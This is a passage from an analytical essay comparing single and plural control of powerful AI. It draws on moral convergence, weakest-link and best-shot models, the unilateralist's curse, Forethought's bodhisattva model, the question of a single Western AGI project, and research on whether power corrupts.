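Some of the case for moral convergence is that many moral disagreements come from different predictions or mistakes in reasoning. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, may simply expect different consequences. AI could help people predict consequences and notice mistakes they would admit if someone pointed them out. It could also be much better at moral philosophy than humans, who may be about as suited to the subject as dogs are to walking on their hind legs, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it. Wealth could help with motivation, because a ruler can spend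 only so much on personal enjoyment. Even a weak wish to do good might then determine how the ruler spends nearly everything else.

People who start with different views would agree on every important point only if something led them to the same answers. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or the value of a good experience might be obvious to anyone who has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse take these possibilities seriously, and note that either would probably lead aliens and AIs to the same view as humans. They find it less plausible that all humans would agree with one another while aliens and AIs reached different conclusions, because shared human preferences seem too vague to settle the details.

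But they think full convergence is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable largely because both are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences can both support a malaria vaccine. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the future with beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences to satisfy.

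They also doubt that wealth will make people altruistic. Billionaires have about $16 trillion and could spend roughly $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give away only around $50 billion a year. Some people may have selfish desires that can never be fully satisfied, such as collecting galaxies. A ruler with a wise AI adviser might not ask it what is truly good, just as politicians usually choose advisers who already share their worldview.

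Actors who agree now may not agree later. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why by comparing moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If their steps are independent, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps puts them about ten times as far apart.

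The correlation formula shows what this would mean for control of AI. Suppose the walk runs along a line from worse values to better ones, everyone starts at the same point, and observers' uncertainty about its position has a variance of 1. Each person's walk adds an independent variance t, which grows as they reflect. The correlation between two people is then 1/(1 + t), and the variance of the average of N people is 1 + t/N. After a little reflection, with t = 0.25, the correlation is 0.8, and the standard deviation is 1.12 for a single ruler's values and 1.00 for the average of a hundred rulers. After much more reflection, with t = 9, the correlation is 0.1 and the standard deviations are 3.16 and 1.04. If reflection works like this, it makes rule by one person much more of a gamble but has little effect on the gamble of averaging a hundred rulers' values.

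However, the random walk only illustrates divergence and isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that nothing pulls people toward a particular view. If good arguments pull people even slightly toward one view, people who start far apart may end up agreeing. Sharing an AI adviser could also make them converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to use superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities, which would lead them to different views. If everyone used the same adviser instead, they might all adopt whatever view its training happened to favour, in which case a thousand rulers would be as risky as one.

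Their main argument against convergence depends on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realists believe. If there are, the correct view may strike most people as bizarre. Some might accept it but not care. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, others might avoid learning what it is, much as people avoid lectures on how much they ought to give to charity.

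If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two people who decide to maximize happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences nobody has had yet. They could also differ about how to reflect, for instance how far to trust their first intuitions.

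How much the actors need to agree depends on how good the future has to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements can lose much of it. If a free, peaceful and rich world would already be close to the best possible, much less agreement is needed, because a utilitarian and a Catholic might both build one. On that view, reflection could reduce σ to almost nothing even if the actors still disagreed about what happiness is.

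Partial convergence on good values can increase the variance of outcomes under single control. If reflection would lead 40 percent of people to good values instead of 10 percent, the average share of control held by people with good values rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With a single ruler, the standard deviation of that share also rises, from 0.30 to 0.49, and it starts to fall only once more than half of people would converge.

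Whether a ruler reflects well may also depend on how many others hold power. Forethought suggests that a lone dictator might be surrounded by yes-men who depend on the dictator for everything, while several power-holders with different ideologies could challenge one another as equals. It expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one power-holder to between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several different ones. But the benefit requires the power-holders to talk to one another, and they might prefer the company of friends and flattering AIs.

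## When the best or the worst actor decides the outcome

In the calculations so far, the future is an average of what the power-holders do. But sometimes one of them decides the outcome for everyone, as when one laboratory shares a vaccine or lets a deadly virus escape.

### Three ways to combine contributions

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences to describe three ways a group's result can depend on its members. Economists call them total effort, weakest link and best shot. Under total effort, a wall's strength depends on the work of all its builders. Under weakest link, attackers will climb over the wall's lowest point, so only the builder who did the least matters. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, so only the builder who did the most matters. An average is the total effort divided by the number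 of builders.

Suppose nine power-holders each get an independent score between 0 and 1 for how well they use their power, with every score equally likely.

| What decides the outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A single power-holder | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| The average of nine | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The best of nine | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The worst of nine | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With nine power-holders instead of one, the standard deviation falls to about a third under every rule, but the mean stays the same only if the outcome is an average. If the worst actor decides, the spread is narrow because the outcome is almost always bad.

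People may also rely on others more under some rules than others. Under best shot, where only the highest wall matters, each builder can hope that somebody else will build it, but under weakest link, where the lowest point matters, nobody can leave the work to others. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people relied on others' contributions most under best shot and least under weakest link, as theory predicts. So a company might spend more on preventing its own accidents than on safety research that any of its competitors could do for everyone.

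Weakest-link groups can still end up with poor walls. Varian reports Jack Hirshleifer's earlier result that such a group can settle at any level of effort from nothing up to some maximum, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. Varian also shows that when some people find the work harder than others do, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, since a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work easy and does it for everyone. These results all assume that every builder wants the city to survive.

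### One good actor among thousands

In Forethought's model of the long-run future, a few unusually good power-holders can determine most of the future's value. The model divides power-holders into three types. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty space that nobody ever touches. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life for people in the Milky Way and don't much care what happens in distant galaxies.

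In the model, the power-holders hold an auction for the resources of space. The easygoers, who are nearly everyone, bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. Distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. Nearly all the resources are in those distant galaxies, so if there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the share of the possible value that the future achieves is

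value = B / (B + R)

or zero if there are none of either. One bodhisattva among ten thousand easygoers is therefore enough to achieve nearly everything, as long as there are no rivals.

If each power-holder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the average value with N power-holders is

mean = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one power-holder wants the distant galaxies. If somebody does, bodhisattvas get a share of p/(p + q) on average. Forethought uses the example of one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The figures below are calculated from the model using those rates.

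| Number of power-holders | Mean value | Standard deviation | Chance of no bodhisattva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.035 | practically zero |

As the number of power-holders grows, the standard deviation of the outcome rises from 0.01 with one to a peak of about 0.42 with around 5,500, then falls. Single control is one of the lowest-variance options in this model because its result is almost certain to be worthless.

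Even a very cautious person should prefer 10,000 power-holders to one in this case, although the outcomes vary more. A group of 10,000 has a 23 percent chance of including at least one bodhisattva and no rivals, which gives the maximum value of 1. A single power-holder has a 0.01 percent chance of producing that value and otherwise produces zero. The larger group is therefore more likely to reach any value above zero. The familiar trade-off appears only with larger numbers. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 almost eliminates the chance of having no bodhisattvas, but also almost eliminates the chance of having no rivals.

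Forethought's estimates imply that anywhere from one person in a million to one in four is a bodhisattva. It estimates that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of that smaller group would start from the right intuitions. Rivals are probably about as common, because they need many of the same traits, such as caring about what happens very far away. But if a tenth of power-holders were rivals and only one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, bodhisattvas would end up with about a thousandth of the value, however many people shared power.

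The model also assumes that a happy Milky Way is worth almost nothing compared with everything else in the universe. If a happy Milky Way achieved most of the possible value, a single easygoer could provide it, and there would be less need to search for a bodhisattva. Forethought thinks moral views on which extra resources matter less and less probably strengthen the case for diversity, though its model doesn't include them.

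Finally, the bodhisattva can buy the galaxies only if others allow it. Forethought's earlier essay on moral convergence warns that under majority rule, most people might ban something they value little but a minority values enormously. A bodhisattva with one vote in 10,000 on a single plan for the universe might achieve nothing.

### One bad or mistaken actor

Suppose that each of N power-holders could ruin everything, and that each independently has a probability p of doing so. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of ruin is

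1 − (1 − p)^N

If each power-holder has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 0.1 percent with a thousand power-holders and 63 percent with a million. The risk also grows over time. If the one-in-a-million chance is per year, a thousand power-holders have a 63 percent chance of causing ruin within a thousand years.

Correlation between the power-holders lowers the risk here, although it undermines averaging. If they are so alike that either all or none of them would cause ruin, the chance of ruin is p no matter how many there are.

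People with good values can still cause a disaster when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each carry out some project alone. Each person estimates the project's value, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful project therefore happens if just one person overestimates its value by enough. For example, if twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols, the planet will get cooler even if nineteen decide against it and only one goes ahead. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

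Suppose a project's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With five people who can each go ahead on their own, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the true value, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further above the true value.

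Power-holders who can each act alone will do too many things. The problem is reversed if each of them can block a project, because they will then do too few. For example, each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four consider good for the world.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can share what they know, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can require a higher estimate before acting. If projects' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They could even let the tallest person decide. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but this removes the bias toward acting because only one person's error matters. Giving one person control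 of a decision therefore has a real advantage. A majority vote does better still in their calculations, because it uses everybody's judgment.

An obvious worry is that this much deference would have suppressed people who were right. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They admit it isn't clear that universal deference would have made history go better, but they note that people may remember successful mavericks more than failed ones, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

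A reply called *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the problem depends on people acting naively on their own impressions. A rational person would notice that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think the project is bad. But if everyone reasoned that way and did nothing, their inaction would reveal nothing about their opinions. So rational people who like the project act only some of the time. In one example from the post, fifteen people each have a 75 percent chance of judging a project correctly, and each person who likes it goes ahead only about 15 percent of the time.

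In that example, caution helps the power-holders a lot, but agreeing to vote helps them much more. If all fifteen are naive, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one will misjudge a bad project and carry it out. The post's model implies that rational people would carry it out about 43 percent of the time and miss a good project about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

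### Adding destroyers

Forethought also adds a fourth type to its model, "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might want to expand through space as fast as possible and waste most of its resources, or might threaten to destroy the universe to get concessions. The average value is then the earlier average multiplied by the chance that there are no destroyers. With one destroyer in every million people, and one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000, calculations from the model give these results:

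| Number of power-holders | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The mean peaks at about 0.48, with around 26,500 power-holders. Adding people to a small group raises the mean because each might be a bodhisattva, and without one there is little for a destroyer to destroy. Once the group probably includes a bodhisattva, another member mainly adds the risk of a destroyer. With a million power-holders, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one destroyer. The outcome is then usually zero and otherwise close to 0.5, so the standard deviation rises again.

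Forethought doubts that one actor could destroy so much. It thinks the most plausible case is that power-holders spread across space and one secretly prepares something terrible. But the others would probably expect this, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they can verify.

### Trade and shared projects

Agreements between power-holders can also raise the average outcome and narrow the spread. Forethought's essay on convergence describes moral trade, in which people exchange favours because each thinks the exchange makes the world better. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both are happier with the world.

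Suppose one power-holder cares only about the Milky Way and another only about distant galaxies, and each controls half of both. One of them is right about what matters, but nobody knows which. If either ruled alone, there would be a 50 percent chance of getting everything that matters and a 50 percent chance of getting nothing. If they divide control and don't trade, the result is certain to be half of what matters. If they trade, so that the first gets the whole Milky Way and the second gets all the distant galaxies, the result is certain to be everything that matters. In this example, trade doubles the average outcome of either alternative.

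Trade works well between power-holders who want different kinds of things. If Annie wants everyone to worship one god and Bob wants everyone to worship another, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two power-holders who both want as much of the universe as possible, for incompatible purposes, may gain hardly anything from trade. Sometimes they can still build something that satisfies both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could create beings with plenty of each.

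Trade also requires the less powerful side to have something to offer. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital beings could pay everyone else to treat those beings well, but not if a single ruler owns everything. Forethought lists concentrated power among the things that could prevent trade from producing a very good future, because when few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view.

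A related kind of agreement is possible even if most power-holders are rivals. Suppose everyone cares mainly about a personal project but also slightly about a shared good, which Forethought calls a moral public good. Let m be the value to each person of a dollar spent on the shared good, relative to a dollar spent on their own project. If m is 0.001, nobody would fund the shared good on their own. But if 2,000 people agree to contribute a dollar each, each gives up something worth 1 and gets something worth 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. In general, N people can gain from such a deal only if N is at least 1/m.

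Forethought guesses that m could be between one in a million and 1, with every tenfold range equally likely. Each tenfold increase in the number of power-holders, up to about a million, would then allow about the same number of additional deals. These deals need enforcement, because each person would be even better off if only the others paid. Forethought's essay on convergence suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break.

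The diversity of the power-holders matters as well as their number, because smaller groups may prefer their own deals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty people each value a dollar spent on their own country's glory at 0.80 and a dollar spent on a shared good at 0.06. If they come from twenty different countries, they do best by all funding the shared good, which gives each of them 20 × 0.06 = 1.20 per dollar contributed. If two come from each of ten countries, every pair does better by funding its own country's glory, which gives each member 2 × 0.80 = 1.60.

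### How many power-holders would be best?

Forethought estimates that a nearly ideal future is most likely with between 10,000 and a million power-holders. That range combines several estimates.

| What more power-holders make likelier | Where the benefit mostly stops |
|---|---|
| At least one bodhisattva | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Enough contributors to a shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Equals who challenge one another | 10 to 100 |
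| Someone who develops rare but important values | 10,000 |
| At least one bodhisattva, if destroyers are possible | 10,000 |

The estimate for rare values assumes that some power-holders would ask AI to make the best case for every moral view humans have ever held, and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. A group that includes such a person has less need for members who already hold each rare view. The estimate with destroyers assumes that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer.

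These numbers come from multiplying guesses together, and Forethought says they are very sensitive to its assumptions. Ten thousand employees of the same company would count as far fewer than 10,000 people picked at random. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the possibility that people who seize it are worse than average. Both favour dividing power more widely, so Forethought thinks the best number overall is probably higher than its range.

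A million people is a tiny fraction of everyone alive, so the model does not directly support sharing control equally among billions. It does suggest that preventing a coup by a small group matters more than preventing a gradual concentration of wealth, because reducing the number of people in power from a million to a few loses nearly all the benefits, while reducing it from a billion to a million loses very little.

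### Threats and war

Bargaining can also make the world worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would have preferred a world without Alice. Forethought's essay on convergence raises the concern that even rare threats could destroy much of the future's value if people sometimes carry them out. Suppose that 99 percent of resources are used for good and 1 percent are used to carry out threats. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the whole future is slightly worse than nothing.

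Good people may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose resources to people who make them. A legal system that banned threats would help, but it isn't clear that all power-holders would agree to one or that it would last. Forethought says it hasn't studied this closely and that researchers publish little about threats because learning about them might encourage people to make them.

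A single ruler has no equals to threaten or fight. Two power-holders form one pair that could go to war, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war that ruins everything, the risk is 0.01 percent for two power-holders and 39 percent for a hundred. Real conflicts aren't independent, since alliances and trade can prevent many wars at once or draw everyone into the same one.

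Divided control can be less likely than a single ruler to end very badly, even when a risk of war lowers its average result. In the first section's example, dividing the future between two rulers kept the average at 59 points and cut the chance of the worst result, 10 points, from 30 percent to 9 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the two rulers fight a war that leaves a future worth 0, the average under divided control falls to about 53. The chance of a result of 10 or below rises to 18 percent, still below the 30 percent under one ruler. The chance of war would have to reach about 23 percent before the two arrangements were equally likely to end that badly.

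### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the more immediate question of whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Merging them would remove one reason to rush, because competing companies may neglect safety to avoid falling behind, especially in the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when slowing down would be most valuable.

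Merging AI companies into one project wouldn't remove all racing, because teams inside the project can compete. Governments could instead keep the companies separate and regulate them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and some customers will choose the safer product.

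The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power could increase its lead, which would let it slow down later without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow a single Western project, and if the project's purpose was to beat China, its leaders might find it politically difficult to pause.

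Protecting AI models from theft is partly a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs to break into only one project to get a powerful model. If five projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. A single project could afford stronger security, probably with government help. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a big enough project might have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks that merging projects would make theft harder but also make China try harder, so it would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China.

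Forethought weighs these uncertain benefits against a clearer drawback, greater concentration of power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or discover that someone had secretly made its AI loyal to them. Competing companies share their models because they would otherwise lose customers, but a single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have access to less powerful AI. Rules could require the project to share its models, but the people running it might ignore those rules once they were powerful enough.

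Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one is probably bad on balance, though it calls the question very unclear. It reaches this conclusion partly because it puts the chance that AI takes over because it has the wrong goals below 10 percent. People who think takeover is much more likely could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour a single project. Forethought also thinks the design of the projects matters more than their number. For example, separate companies could need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model, or a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with companies that sell them.

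### Can many people safely have powerful AI?

The boldest advocates of concentration think that plural control couldn't last if it gave many people AI capable of inventing weapons and building better AI. In past balances of power, no ruler could suddenly invent a weapon that made everyone else's obsolete. With superhuman AI, whoever attacks first might win permanently, which would favour the most ruthless. Defenders would have to counter every new weapon, because an attacker could win with a single one that nobody could stop.

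Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse a contest in which the weakest defender determines how good the defence is and the strongest attacker determines how good the attack is. If powerful AI puts the world in this situation, giving more people access to AI strengthens the best attack and weakens the worst defence. The only way to prevent disaster might then be to watch every computer and workshop that could produce a weapon. As manufacturing gets smaller and cheaper, that could mean watching almost everybody, and whoever ran the surveillance would have so much power that plural control would end.

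Naam, who argues for widespread access to powerful AI, thinks AI is much more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He points out that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control over printing presses because they could spread evil. He thinks restrictions on dangerous AI could themselves lead to totalitarianism, and that broad access makes the world safer by letting people secure their own systems. In cybersecurity, he expects attackers to have the advantage for a while and defenders to have it in the long run. He notes that many attackers already use closed commercial models after bypassing their restrictions, so keeping models closed doesn't keep them away from criminals. He would like different developers' AI systems to be used to check one another.

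Naam's case is strongest for software. Once one person fixes a flaw, everyone else can copy the fix with little effort, so finding the fix is a best-shot problem. Installing it is still a weakest-link problem if one neglected computer gives access to the rest of a network. Biological defence is harder. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to manufacture it and distribute it to billions, and the virus could spread in the meantime.

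The comparison with printing is weaker because a press can't invent a weapon its owner has never heard of. Naam would change his mind if he thought one model could cause extinction, so much of the disagreement is about whether an attack on that scale is possible, how many people could carry it out, and whether anyone could stop it. If such an attack is possible and can't be stopped, widespread access becomes very dangerous even if nearly everyone is good. If every serious attack has a defence that people can put in place in time, the case for total surveillance mostly disappears.

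Many people can have power over the future without each having the means to destroy it. Ten thousand power-holders could own separate parts of the universe and trade freely, but need a majority vote before anyone builds something that could kill everyone. They could jointly run the surveillance needed to enforce this, perhaps with encryption and AI inspectors that answer only questions about weapons. This would keep the benefits of many owners while reducing the danger from any one of them. But the group would need to be strong enough to stop any member from breaking the rules, without giving the people who run its inspections and weapons the ability to take over.

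## How a single ruler is selected, changed by power and replaced

The calculations so far use rulers drawn at random from a pool of candidates, but a real sole ruler would first have to win a contest or satisfy whoever does the choosing. The ruler would then hold enormous power, and every past ruler has eventually died or lost office. Each of these stages can change how good rulers are on average, how much they differ, or both.

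### Winning the post

Suppose 10 percent of the people in a pool have good values, and the value of the future is proportional to the share of control that people with good values hold. A group picked at random from this pool then achieves, on average, 10 percent of the maximum value. The average under a single ruler, as a share of that maximum, is the chance that this person has good values, so single control does better on average only if selection raises that chance above 10 percent. Selection can also make the group that holds power under plural control better or worse than a random one, and the single ruler then has to beat that group's average instead.

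Suppose 10 percent of candidates have good values. A contest for power could make the chance of a good ruler lower than that. If each person with bad values is twice as likely to win as each person with good values, perhaps because they are readier to lie and threaten, the winner has good values with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 5 percent. Careful screening could improve the odds. If a test passes 80 percent of good candidates and 20 percent of bad ones, someone chosen at random from those who pass is good with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent.

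Defenders of centralized rule have long appealed to screening, arguing that a society has more reason to choose its rulers well when a few people decide everything. Sah gives the example of the Chinese bureaucracy, which for more than two thousand years used elaborate methods to choose a very small group of powerful officials. The emperor himself sometimes ran the examinations. The British Empire also chose small elites by strict tests and then gave them full authority over its colonies.

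Sah agrees that this is better than bribery or nepotism, but sees limits to it. Once people understand a selection system, a larger share of those who pass do so because of paid coaching rather than ability. In the example above, if coaching lets 60 percent of bad candidates pass, the chance that a successful candidate is good drops from 31 percent to 13 percent. Selection systems also change more slowly than a society's needs, and nobody can fully foresee which qualities will matter. A larger group of power-holders is more likely to include some people with the qualities that turn out to be needed.

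Testing for good values is probably harder than testing for ability, because a selfish candidate can work out what an unselfish one would say, while a candidate who can't do algebra can't fake it. Choosing the examiner is also a problem. Imperial China's exams selected officials who answered to an emperor, but a sole ruler of the world would answer to nobody, so an examiner who could actually award that post would already hold most of the power.

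Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, worries that people who are more willing to act unethically to gain or keep power may be more likely to have it, and may then convince themselves that what they did was right. An organization that looks likely to gain enormous power may also attract people who want to take it over.

Winning most offices today takes broad support, so many leaders rise because others trust them. The boldest defenders of single control cite this as a reason to think that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. But a contender whose AI can do the work of an army and a civil service needs much less support, so being trusted would help less.

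These defenders most fear the rare people who enjoy cruelty. If one person in a hundred enjoys cruelty, and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to win supreme power, the chance that the ruler is one of them is about 9 percent.

### Does secure power make people worse or better?

The boldest defenders of single control are among the few people who argue against Lord Acton's familiar remark that power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely. They accept that the struggle for power has usually made people worse, but they think that power nobody can threaten would usually make people better.

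Optimists about a single ruler start from the idea that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape people's behaviour and eventually their character. In the past, a king who was overthrown could be killed along with his family, and he needed his subjects' labour and taxes to stay in power. In the optimists' view, a ruler protected by obedient AI would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could make everybody rich with one instruction. They think that over decades or centuries, with an honest adviser and critics who are free to speak, such a ruler would have ample opportunity to mature.

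On this view, one person's permanent control of AI has a 90 to 99 percent chance of leading to a good or very good future, and a 1 to 10 percent chance of leading to a very bad one. Those who hold it call these figures highly uncertain. Even if the figures are right, the expected value depends on how bad the bad cases are. With a 5 percent chance of a terrible future, the expected value is positive only if that future is less than 19 times as bad as the good one is good.

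Defenders also expect secure reflection to make a ruler's values more coherent, which would widen the spread of outcomes. A mostly kind ruler would become consistently kind, and a mostly cruel one consistently cruel. Suppose 95 percent of possible rulers start at +0.3 on a scale from −1 (consistently cruel) to +1 (consistently kind), and 5 percent start at −0.3. The average is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.13. If reflection moves everyone to the nearer end of the scale, the average rises to 0.90 and the standard deviation to 0.44, so single control would have a better expected outcome but also carry more risk.

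Critics reply that subjects have usually been worse off when their rulers were less accountable. The same man, Leopold II of Belgium, treated Belgians fairly well and the people of the Congo appallingly. Defenders answer that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone for it. But a ruler who needs nothing from people has no practical reason to keep them around, and he could create new beings whose company he prefers. Even a ruler who means well could force a religion on everyone or try to turn gay people straight.

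Comfort might also stop a ruler's moral growth. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment may never feel the need. If a three-year-old got everything they asked for and faced only the difficulties they chose, it would be hard to predict what kind of adult they would become. It may be just as hard to predict what an adult ruler would become after a century of the same treatment.

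Defenders of centralized control can answer the worry about flattery by arguing that a well-made obedient AI would flatter only on request. Courtiers flatter kings without being asked, so a king may never learn that he is being misled. A ruler who asked an AI for flattery would remember asking. This would help a ruler who wants the truth, but people often knowingly avoid their critics, and remembering that they did so doesn't usually bother them much.

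Cotton-Barratt's account of how power corrupts doesn't depend on fear. Most people have a mixture of generous and selfish desires, and society rewards the generous ones. Because others can partly see through pretense, it is often easier to become more generous than to fake it. A very powerful person no longer depends on these rewards and hears less criticism, so selfish desires have more room to grow. He concedes to the optimists that someone with absolute power would at least no longer need to do wrong to get more of it.

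Rulers have faced threats from rivals, which probably made them worse, and have needed other people's approval, which probably made them better. Absolute power would remove both pressures. There is little historical evidence of how a ruler would behave without either, because no ruler has ever been free of both.

### Experiments on power

Laboratory experiments can give people power without making them compete for it, which separates the effect of power from the effect of selection. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two such experiments with real money for *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and for every 5 units a leader gained by taking more, the followers lost 6.

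In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more selfish choices when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions after learning what participants thought a responsible leader should do. People who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power. Selfish choices were most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

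Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a simple model. Let x be the amount the leader takes, n the most that social norms allow, g the gain from each unit taken, and c the guilt or discomfort from each unit beyond the norm. Leaving out the money the leader starts with, the leader's benefit is

benefit = gx − c × max(x − n, 0)

A leader takes more than the norm allows whenever g is greater than c. The model assumes that c falls as power grows, because powerful people feel less bound by norms.

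Both sides of the dispute about absolute power fit into this model. Cotton-Barratt's account implies that c becomes very small, because nobody can reward or punish the ruler. The optimists' account implies that g becomes very small too, because someone who already owns everything gains almost nothing by taking more. The experiments kept g fixed, so they tested only the first effect. Wealth doesn't reduce g for everything a ruler might want. Food and houses would no longer be scarce, but a ruler could still gain from making other people admire him, obey him or share his religion.

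Other research gives a less consistent picture. Zhu, He and Sun's *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, on the effects of temporarily making people feel powerful. It found no significant overall effect on how much people helped others, although the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others. Another meta-analysis, of 132 samples, found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and status, meaning the respect of others, with less. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked only at helpful acts that bring the helper no extra status and, according to its title, found that power promotes helping more than status does.

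Attempts to replicate studies of power have had mixed results. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records one attempt to replicate an influential study of whether power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. The attempt found no evidence of the effect. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority* records a successful replication of an economics experiment on power and motivation.

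Part of the problem may be that studies commonly ask people to remember a time when they had power. Lammers et al. found that the effect on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. This could explain why some studies find an effect in one group of people but not in another. Many of these experiments also test the effects of remembering power, which may be very different from those of having it.

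The findings would be consistent with each other if power mainly strengthens people's existing tendencies. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports on a review of more than 400 studies, led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, which concluded that power amplifies people's emotions and existing traits. In two experiments described in an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, power made people cheat more if they had just been thinking of reasons for cheating, and less if they had been thinking of reasons against it.

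In terms of the diversification argument, amplification increases σ but may not change μ. If power makes every ruler's good and bad qualities 50 percent more pronounced, the standard deviation of a single ruler's effect also grows by 50 percent. Dividing control would then reduce the spread in two ways, because it averages the effects of more people and amplifies each person's traits less. But participants in these studies had a little power for a short time in a laboratory, and a ruler who stays secure for a century might change in ways the studies couldn't detect.

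### Bad aims and bad decisions

Many disasters under dictators came from bad information rather than cruelty. A Soviet regional party chief once promised Khrushchev he would triple his region's meat production. Farms then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years, and the party chief killed himself in disgrace. Mao ordered a campaign against sparrows because they ate grain, but they also ate insects that damaged crops. A capable, honest AI could have warned both leaders. The boldest defenders of control by a single ruler think this kind of mismanagement has killed far more people under dictatorships than malice has, so they expect AI to remove most of the danger.

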